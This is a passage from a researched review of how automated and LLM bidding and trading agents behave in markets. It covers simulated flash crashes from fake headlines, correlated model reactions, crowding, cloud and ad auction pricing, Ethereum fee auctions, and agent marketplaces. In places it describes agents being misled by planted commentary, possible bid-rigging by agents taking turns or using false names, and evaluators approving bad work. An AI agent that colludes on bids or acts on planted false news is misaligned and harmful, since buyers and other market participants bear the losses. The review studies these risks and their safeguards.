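Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a stock worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made one decision every 240 seconds, the time a popular trading system took to reach one in their tests. The agents made their decisions at staggered times, and each bought or sold with the probabilities measured for its model. Whenever the price was below $100, other traders bought 80 shares a second for each dollar of the gap.

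This last rule makes it possible to estimate how far steady selling pushes the price down:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

For a large seller that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the formula gives a fall of $2.50. The simulated fall was 2.6%. After the fake headline, about 373 of 400 DeepSeek agents receive the news and sell about 112,000 shares in total. They sell slightly fewer shares than the large seller, but they do so within one four-minute decision cycle, or about 467 shares a second. At that rate, the formula gives a fall of $5.83.

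In the simulation, the price fell by 9.6% on average. The extra fall probably came from agents selling everything in one order when the market was already volatile, so that each order moved the price more than usual. When Wang and Saxena removed the effect of volatility, 200 agents no longer caused a crash in any run.

A price fall of at least 5% counted as a flash crash. The fake headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 400. Staggering the agents' clocks made no difference because they all still acted within the same four minutes. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, the market crashed in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% of runs with 600.

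Agents could also make a crash worse without any false news. Wang and Saxena simulated a large sale, similar to the one in 2010, that lowered the price by 9.2% when no agents were present. With 400 DeepSeek agents, which tend to sell when prices fall, the price fell by 17.3%. With 400 Gemini agents, it fell by 10.8%. Luna agents had no effect because they ignored price changes. Faster DeepSeek agents, which decided every minute, deepened the fall to 35.9% because they sold while the large sale was still under way.

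The crashes don't seem to depend on the shortcut of having agents follow fixed probabilities instead of thinking about the market as it changed. In a further test, Luna made a fresh decision for each agent during the ten minutes after the headline, and the market still crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and all five runs with 400. A more important limitation is that the simulated stock was thinly traded. A stock five times as easy to trade needed about 1,500 agents to crash.

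### Why the models agree

FARSIGHT shows that three models react similarly to one headline. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied seven models in 64 market situations. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between a stock's price and its true value, then checked whether the rest moved together across models.

If N agents each have a remaining part with variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents is ρ, the variance of their average is

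(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As more agents join, the left-hand term shrinks because independent errors cancel out, but ρσ² stays the same. In Ross and colleagues' data, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of agents would remove only about half of the variance.

More capable models were more alike, but two models from the same company were not reliably more alike than two from different companies. The evidence on capability is weaker than 21 independent results because Ross and colleagues compared only seven models, in 21 overlapping pairs. But it is consistent with FARSIGHT, where mixing the three models didn't prevent the headline crash. A platform can't count on its agents to react differently just because they come from different vendors.

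Similar reactions among agents are useful when their information is right. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. But when every agent read commentary claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high, pricing errors with only language models trading were five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The commentary also told agents to trade on a lower estimate, so some of the error may have come from following instructions rather than misjudging the value.

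### Halts and hard limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena tested several ways of stopping the crashes. The table shows the average of the deepest falls with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | After the fake headline | During the large sale |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |
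| Loss and position limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt and limits together | 1.1% | 9.2% |

Limit Up-Limit Down, the US circuit breaker that pauses trading in single stocks, didn't trigger in any of 300 headline runs. This was because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes, and the five-minute average that sets the breaker's price band fell along with the price.

The automatic halt stopped the agents from placing new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall within a minute. A simple program applied it without waiting for a language model to respond. The limits capped each agent's holding and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. Together, the halt and the limits eliminated the flash crashes after the headline and the agents' entire contribution to the larger fall.

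Loss limits have to stop an agent from trading without making it sell. When Wang and Saxena had agents sell automatically at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because each group's sales pushed other agents past their limits.

Requiring a second source works only if the source is independent and agents don't also react to prices. When the check failed for half of 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs. Owners also can't assume that a model will recognise false news. Gemini sold in only 28% of tests when shown a false tweet from 2013 about explosions at the White House, often because it recognised the hoax. When the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President" in the tweet, it sold in 96%.

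The agents' own trading can trigger the automatic halt when nothing is wrong. The halt stopped 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times per calm hour. A less sensitive setting reduced this to 1.5.

### Undercutting in a task auction

The Crash studied posted prices and FARSIGHT studied a stock market. Neither tested a task auction, so the following examples are inferences from how the two kinds of collapse work.

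Suppose three equally good agents can each do a task for 30, and each also pays 20 a day to reserve computers. A buyer offers six tasks a day, with a price ceiling of 100. If each agent does two tasks at 45, it makes a daily profit of 10. If one agent bids 44 and wins all six, it makes 64, while its rivals lose 20 each. The rivals then bid lower, and the price falls towards 30, at which no agent can cover the cost of its computers. Two of the agents eventually leave, and the last one can charge 100.

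A second-price rule wouldn't prevent this. If all three agents bid their cost of 30, the price is 30 from the first day. The rule makes it safe to bid the cost of a task, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent wins enough work, at a high enough price, to cover its fixed costs. Bids could also fall below 30 if agents underestimate what the work will cost. Chiu and colleagues warn that agents with a poor idea of their own abilities may underprice their work. Prices also fell in AI-Work, but the work there cost nothing, so no agent could go bankrupt by underpricing it.

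An auction that compares every bid resembles the harshest version of the experiment in The Crash, in which customers saw all five firms. But task agents have some protection that those firms lacked, because they don't have to buy stock before they know whether they will sell it, and an agent with time for only two of the day's six tasks has to leave the other four to its rivals. Undercutting is therefore most dangerous when one owner can run unlimited copies of an agent and its competitors have high fixed costs.

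A minimum price would slow the fall in prices, but the buyer would pay more, and sellers that want to collude would have a price to agree on. Trivedi and colleagues suggest entering the platform's own model as a bidder. This wouldn't help the agents that are losing money, but the last remaining agent couldn't charge 100 if the platform's model would do the task for 50.

### Many agents dropping or claiming work at once

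Prices could instead rise if many agents quit at once. Suppose 400 agents are each working on an hour-long task when a false warning spreads that a software library they all use steals passwords, and 373 of them drop their tasks within four minutes. Even if the remaining 27 were free immediately, they would need almost 14 hours to do the abandoned work. Any buyer with a deadline would have to pay whatever those agents asked.

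The price would then rise, not fall as it does in a stock market. That should limit the exit, because higher pay gives agents a reason to return, whereas a falling share price made the DeepSeek agents sell more. But agents might also treat other agents' withdrawals as evidence that the warning was true, and then withdrawals would lead to more withdrawals.

Agents can also crowd into the same work. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested language models that sent jobs to two servers, with no bids or prices. In one test, nine agents each had one job left and one round to finish it. Server A could take six jobs and server B two. All the agents received the same correct news that A was working again after a failure. In all 24 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that also knew how A could recover, all nine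 chose A, so three jobs failed while B went unused. An agent that chose B would have been certain to finish its job.

The agents here had correct information but failed because they all used it in the same way, whereas outdated information caused the crowding in the older simulations of computational ecosystems. Ezaki and colleagues found a simple remedy for two other models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When they gave each agent in a group a different number, without saying what it was for, the agents spread out more and finished more jobs.

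In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) found that seven very small models overloaded a scarce resource more often than agents that decided by independent coin flips. But Johnson matched the odds of the coin flips to the available capacity, and an outside program turned the models' predictions into decisions, so the result is weaker evidence about how AI agents choose work.

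A single auction prevents this kind of crowding, because the auctioneer gives each task to one agent however many bid for it. Crowding becomes a danger when agents must choose between several auctions or platforms. If nine agents all enter an auction with six tasks, three get nothing, while two tasks elsewhere receive no bids. Prices might spread the agents out by making the crowded auction less profitable, or might draw them all to whichever platform paid best an hour ago.

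A task platform could adapt Wang and Saxena's halt by freezing withdrawals for a few minutes when an unusual number of agents leave at once. That would give someone time to check the warning, but if the warning were true, the freeze would keep agents working with dangerous software. Pausing the affected tasks without reassigning them would be safer. A loss limit should stop an agent from bidding for new tasks but let it finish those it has. Cancelling its existing tasks would add to the backlog, much as automatic selling deepened the crashes in FARSIGHT.

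## Evidence from automated auctions in commercial use

Programs were bidding against each other with real money long before language models could. They buy computing time, advertising space and places in queues of financial transactions. Most are much simpler than LLM agents, but their auctions have real customers and operators. An operator can change the rules when it dislikes the results, a possibility that simulations usually leave out.

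### Amazon's spot prices

In December 2009, Amazon began to auction spare data-centre capacity to the public. Each customer bid the most it would pay per hour for a virtual machine, which is a rented share of a computer. The machine ran as long as the bid was at least the current "spot price", and every customer paid that price whatever it had bid. If the price rose above a customer's bid, Amazon shut the machine down and didn't charge for the unfinished hour.

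Amazon said that the price changed with supply and demand. Suppose it has three machines to rent and receives bids of 10, 8, 7, 5 and 4 cents. One auction that fits Amazon's description gives the machines to the three highest bidders and charges each the highest losing bid, 5 cents. If Amazon also has a hidden reserve price (a minimum) of 6 cents, the same three customers win but pay 6. An observer who sees only the published price might conclude that somebody had bid 6.

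Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues (2013), in *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing*, argued that such a reserve set the price almost all the time. They studied 64 price histories, for eight types of machine in four regions with two operating systems. For each possible bid, they calculated the share of time between January and July 2010 that it would have kept a machine running. Within a narrow band of prices, that share rose in a straight line as the bid increased, and the pattern was much the same across markets. Independent customers would be very unlikely to produce it in so many separate markets. The prices they checked also had no weekly cycle, although use of three other clouds did.

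A simple random formula reproduced the prices inside the band:

new price change = −0.7 × previous change + random amount

After a rise of 1 cent, for example, the price tended to fall by 0.7 cents. Prices were above the band only 2% of the time on average, and Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues concluded that prices hardly ever reflected customers' bids during the other 98%. This is an inference, because Amazon didn't disclose its method. But the band disappeared in October 2011, within days of the paper's first acceptance for publication, and the suddenness of the change is further evidence that the earlier prices were artificial.

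If the reserve ignored customers' bids, it gave them no new reason to bid less than the capacity was worth to them. The harm was that the published prices misled people about demand. Researchers had modeled the market assuming that the prices came from real bids. A bidding agent trained on the same history would have learned much more about Amazon's formula than about its rivals. Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda later told the trade magazine DCD that the problem was Amazon's statement that its prices followed supply and demand, not the reserve itself.

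The timing of price changes also left a loophole for customers. In early 2010, the price never changed within an hour of the previous change, but it often changed in the next half-hour. A customer could start a machine 31 minutes after a change and bid exactly the current price. The price then had about a 50% chance of changing before the customer's first hour was over. In about half of those cases it rose, and Amazon shut the machine down, so the customer had used it for free for an average of 45 minutes. Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues don't report that anyone did this. By February 2011, Amazon had made the timing in its main eastern US region almost completely random, which closed the loophole there.

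### Defensive bids and the end of bidding

Customers also made the spot market unstable while trying to protect their own work. The spot price was the highest bid that Amazon could not fulfil, as Chelupati and Pary explain in the Amazon blog post *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model*. Customers paid only this price, even if they bid more, so a very high bid seemed a safe way to keep their machines running.

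Suppose ten customers each bid $1,000 an hour for one of ten machines, and everyone else bids 5 cents or less. All ten pay 5 cents. Then Amazon takes one machine back for its own use. One of the $1,000 bids now goes unfulfilled, so the other nine customers owe $1,000 an hour.

In Amazon's spot market for cloud computing, one customer had placed several bids of $999.99 to avoid interruption, and the spot price jumped to that amount when demand used up the spare capacity, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Price Spikes Impact Amazon Spot Cloud Market*. Steve Fox, the head of a company that resells Amazon's computing services, told DCD that customers kept outbidding each other in this way until some prices reached about 1,000 times their usual level. Amazon then capped prices at ten times the ordinary rate for a machine, which limited the damage, but customers still had a reason to bid more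 than a machine was worth to them.

Amazon ended bidding for EC2 Spot machines on November 28, 2017. According to AWS's announcement, *Amazon EC2 Spot introduces new pricing model* (2017), prices would adjust gradually to long-term trends in supply and demand. Customers could still set a maximum price, but a higher bid no longer took a machine away from another customer.

*Analyzing AWS Spot Instance Pricing* (Wolski, Krintz and colleagues, 2018) compared prices in 90-day periods before and after the change for 862 combinations of machine type and data centre. The "middle 95%" column leaves out the most extreme increases and decreases.

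| Amazon region | Average change | Median change | Average change, middle 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| us-east-1 | +37% | +3% | +11% |
| us-east-2 | +43% | +30% | +36% |
| us-west-1 | +61% | +20% | +50% |
| us-west-2 | +59% | +9% | +19% |

The median increases are much smaller than the averages, so a minority of machine types accounts for much of the rise. Comparing the two periods also can't separate the effect of the new pricing rule from the effects of other changes in supply and demand.

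Reliability is harder to judge. Chelupati and Pary reported that Amazon had interrupted fewer than 5% of spot machines on average in the previous 30 days, and that interruptions had become much rarer. But after stable prices replaced the auction, customers could no longer predict interruptions or reduce their risk by bidding more. Wolski's team had developed a method for calculating a bid that would keep a machine running for a day with 99% probability, and a group of universities planned to rely on it. The method stopped working because Amazon now used a secret rule to choose which machines to interrupt.

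The cloud company Rackspace revived auctions for computing time in 2024 to sell its own spare capacity, according to its *History of Spot Instances*.

### The complaint about Amazon's advertising auctions

A current lawsuit concerns a different kind of hidden reserve, one that can depend on the winner's own bid. On August 31, 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 22 states sued Amazon over its auctions for advertising space in search results. They allege that Amazon told advertisers the auctions were second-price but often charged winners up to their full bids. Amazon denies misleading anyone.

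Value Added Resource's *FTC, 22 States Say Amazon Secretly Charged $20B+ In Ad Auction Surcharges* reports an example from Amazon's training materials in which three sellers bid $0.75, $0.60 and $0.45, and the highest bidder wins and pays about $0.61. The FTC alleges that Amazon secretly added what it called a "soft reserve price" in 2019.

Amazon explains in its published reply how its two reserves work. A bid below the hard reserve can't enter the auction. A winner who bid above the soft reserve pays the soft reserve, and a winner who bid below it pays their full bid. The table applies these rules to the seller who bid $0.75.

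| Soft reserve | Seller pays |
|---|---|
| None | $0.61 |
| $0.70 | $0.70 |
| $0.90 | $0.75 |

An ordinary reserve of $0.90 would have left the space unsold, but a soft reserve at that price turns the auction into a first-price one. The bidder could then have saved 13 cents by bidding $0.62, but it would have no reason to try this if it believed the auction was second-price.

According to the FTC, advertisers in Amazon's largest programme paid their full bid for 30% to 40% of their wins in 2021, 70% in 2022 and about 80% in 2024. The agency quotes an internal document that refers to an "invented auction participant". The Next Web's *Nobody can predict Amazon's ad reserve prices, including Amazon* reports that the authorities put the extra cost to advertisers at more than $20 billion since 2019. Gans points out that the 80% figure doesn't measure overpayment, because a seller who bid $0.75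 when the next bid was $0.74 would have paid its full bid under an honest second-price rule too.

Amazon argues that it has told advertisers in its advertising software since 2018 that a bid is the most they could pay, and that the misleading training materials reached few people. It also argues that advertisers respond to results rather than to descriptions of the auction. Adjusted for inflation, the average cost of a click stayed flat from 2019 to 2024, while the share of clicks that led to a purchase grew by 24% from 2021 to 2025. Amazon attributes this to choosing more relevant advertisements. In 2024, about 92% of the winners had not made the highest bid.

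The Next Web notes that Amazon is answering a complaint about disclosure with figures about outcomes, and that both sides' claims could be true. A flat average cost doesn't show what advertisers would have paid under the rule they were told about. Amazon also reports that average winning bids fell by half, which it attributes to relevance coming to matter more than price. But advertisers who had learned to shade their bids could have produced a similar fall.

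An example from Amazon shows how strongly automated bidders can react to each other. When an advertiser stopped bidding on certain keywords, its competitors' average bids for them fell from $15.96 to $2.74. The programs had adjusted to the conditions they detected, as Amazon says advertisers do. But a program that receives a high charge needs a way to determine whether a rival or the platform caused it.

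### When bidders could notice

Gans's analysis of dishonest auctioneers showed that an advertiser has to vary its bids to detect a soft reserve if its reports don't show when it was charged its own bid. It can then work out what the extra wins from higher bids cost.

Suppose a bid of $5 wins 50 placements and a bid of $6 wins 60. In a real second-price auction, the higher bid adds only the ten placements for which the best rival bid was between $5 and $6. Those ten cost between $5 and $6 each, and the other 50 cost the same as before. If the platform always charges winners their own bids, the total cost rises from $250 to $360. That is an increase of $11 per extra placement, which is impossible under the second-price rule. Gans suggests that records of these incremental costs could help distinguish the FTC's account from Amazon's.

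In Gans's model, an advertiser with only a slight suspicion learns slowly because it lowers its bid only slightly, which reveals almost nothing. With flags, its total loss compared with a fully informed advertiser stays below a fixed limit, however long it bids. But the loss can grow without limit with average figures if rivals sometimes bid more than the placement is worth to the advertiser, even though the advertiser eventually learns the truth.

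If all the advertisers are alike and know about the soft reserve, they shade their bids until the platform earns no more than it would from a second-price auction. Any extra revenue therefore comes from advertisers that have not adjusted. While only some have adjusted, the placement can also go to an advertiser that values it less. For example, an advertiser that knows the rule might bid $6 for a placement worth $10 to it, and lose to another that trusts the platform and bids its full value of $8. Disclosing the charges would leave advertisers with more of the gains, but removing the surcharge would also restore efficiency.

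Gans, who has consulted for Amazon on unrelated matters, doesn't judge whether the allegations are true. He also models advertisers as learning in a well-defined way. If a reverse auction for tasks had the equivalent of a soft reserve, payments would repeatedly fall to exactly what the agent asked for.

### Bidding for a place in Ethereum's queue

Bidders on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, can check what others paid without relying on the operator. Each transaction offers a fee, and the operators who assemble transactions into blocks have usually put those with higher fees first. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2020) describes how trading bots turned this ordering into an auction.

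If two exchanges on Ethereum quote different prices for the same token, the first bot to trade can profit from the difference. Bots competing to trade first could see each other's waiting transactions, so each kept replacing its own with a copy that offered a higher fee. Daian and colleagues call this a priority gas auction, after "gas", Ethereum's unit of computing work.

The auction was expensive partly because losers also paid. A losing bot's transaction often still entered the block and failed, and the bot owed a fee for the computing it had used. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a loser pays a fifth of its bid. Bot A has bid 100 and bot B 95. If B stops, it loses 19. If it raises its bid to 110 and wins, it loses 10. Each bot may therefore have reason to keep bidding even after the bids exceed the value of the prize.

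The repeated bids also took up space in the network and drove up fees for other users. Daian and colleagues warned that the operators who order the transactions could take these profits themselves. Large enough profits might also tempt operators to rewrite recent blocks, which would damage the ledger the market depends on.

Until August 2021, each Ethereum transaction paid what it bid. Since then, a formula has set a base fee, which rises when the previous block was fuller than a target and falls when it was emptier, by at most 12.5% per block. The network destroys the base fee instead of paying it to whoever assembled the block, so anyone who filled their own blocks with fake transactions to raise the fee would not collect the increase.

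The reform made it much easier for ordinary users to choose a fee, but bots still compete because a user can add a tip to get ahead in the queue, and only one bot can be first. Much of the bidding had already begun to move to private channels such as Flashbots, which started in 2021. Bots send these channels sealed bids that their rivals can't see, and a losing bid usually costs nothing. This reduced the congestion from public bidding wars, but the bots have to trust whoever receives the bids, as bidders do in any sealed auction.

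### Solver auctions

Some exchanges on Ethereum auction the work of carrying out a trade, which makes them closer to task auctions. On CoW Protocol, a user signs an order such as "sell one token for at least $2,000". Programs called solvers compete by proposing ways to fill a batch of orders, and the protocol chooses among the proposals by how much more they offer than the users' minimum prices.

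The minimum does not guarantee the user the best available price. If the user could get $2,100 elsewhere and only one solver responds, that solver could deliver $2,010 and try to keep the remaining $90. CoW's rules therefore forbid solvers from filling orders at clearly worse prices than the main exchanges offer. They also forbid inflating a proposal's score, for instance with worthless tokens created for the purpose. Solvers must post a bond, and the organisation that governs the protocol can deduct penalties from it.

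In February 2023, an attacker took about $166,000 from the protocol's trading contract. A solver run by the company Barter had given a second contract permission to move money out of the trading contract, and the second contract had a flaw that anyone could exploit. According to the project's governance records, its members voted to recover the loss from the solver's bond. A better auction rule would not have prevented the theft, because the thief was an outsider exploiting the solver's mistake. The bond was an effective remedy because it was large enough to cover the loss and the ledger recorded what had happened.

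CoW can also check a solver's work within seconds, because anyone can see how many tokens the user received. If a solver delivers $2,010 instead of $2,100, the shortfall is visible. Most tasks for LLM agents have no such measure, so there may be nothing to compare a programming agent's mediocre work with.

### Marketplaces for agents

Marketplaces where AI agents do paid work now exist, but public evidence about their bidding is scarce. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched one in June 2026. In *SoK*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 systems and standards for commerce between agents, including OKX's proposal for a payment protocol, which they classify as a broker for payment requests. Such a protocol governs how money moves after a buyer and an agent have agreed, so it doesn't show how the marketplace chooses among agents or how often a bad bid wins.

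Sun and colleagues classify none of the 12 systems as primarily an auction. Virtuals, for example, holds the buyer's money in escrow until an evaluator approves the work, and the payment standard x402 uses posted prices. In Bittensor, participants who have staked money score each other's work, and the scores determine rewards. Sun and colleagues find that Bittensor limits how much a dishonest group can take from honest participants under certain conditions, but doesn't make truthful scoring the best policy.

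Marketplaces can also choose agents by reputation instead of holding an auction. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) proposes that the Agentverse marketplace rank agents by ability, reputation, price and availability. An agent could then win work by improving its reputation instead of its offer. Under ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reviews on Ethereum, a review doesn't have to include evidence that the reviewer bought anything.

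Payment after the work can also be manipulated. Under another draft standard, ERC-8183, the buyer can choose the evaluator, and the evaluator doesn't have to post a deposit. If the evaluator doesn't respond before the deadline, the buyer gets its money back. A dishonest buyer could appoint an evaluator that stays silent and keep the finished work without paying. An evaluator that favoured the agent could approve bad work.

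Sun and colleagues tested the standard's escrow contract on a private copy of Ethereum. The tasks involved documents that a program could check. The table shows how many submissions the escrow paid for under three arrangements.

| Who decides | Bad work paid | Good work paid |
|---|---|---|
| An appointed evaluator, at its own discretion | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| An automatic check that only the evaluator can start | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
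| An automatic check that the agent can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The automatic check stopped payment for bad work, but an honest agent could be sure of being paid only if it could start the check itself. Sun and colleagues designed the cases to expose failures, so the figures show what the contract allows but don't measure how often real evaluators behave this way. The remedy also works only for tasks that a program can check, which excludes much of what buyers want from language models.

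Even in simple purchases, it matters whether the buyer pays before or after the service does the work. In two tests of x402 with its default settings, the service did the work and then the payment failed. With payment in advance, the buyer in both tests paid and received nothing. Neither order protects both sides unless an escrow or similar mechanism holds the money until the service delivers.

Many of these systems keep public records of payments, but Sun and colleagues stress that a recorded approval isn't evidence that the work met the buyer's requirements. The records also generally lack the information most useful for studying the bidding. Researchers need the losing bids to tell whether bidders are taking turns to win, the owner of each account to detect false names, and the actual cost of the work to distinguish a low-cost agent from one that has underestimated the job.

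The lack of documented bid-rigging on these services is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Amazon's customers had complete price histories for its spot market, and it still took a detailed statistical study to suggest that their bids had rarely set the price.
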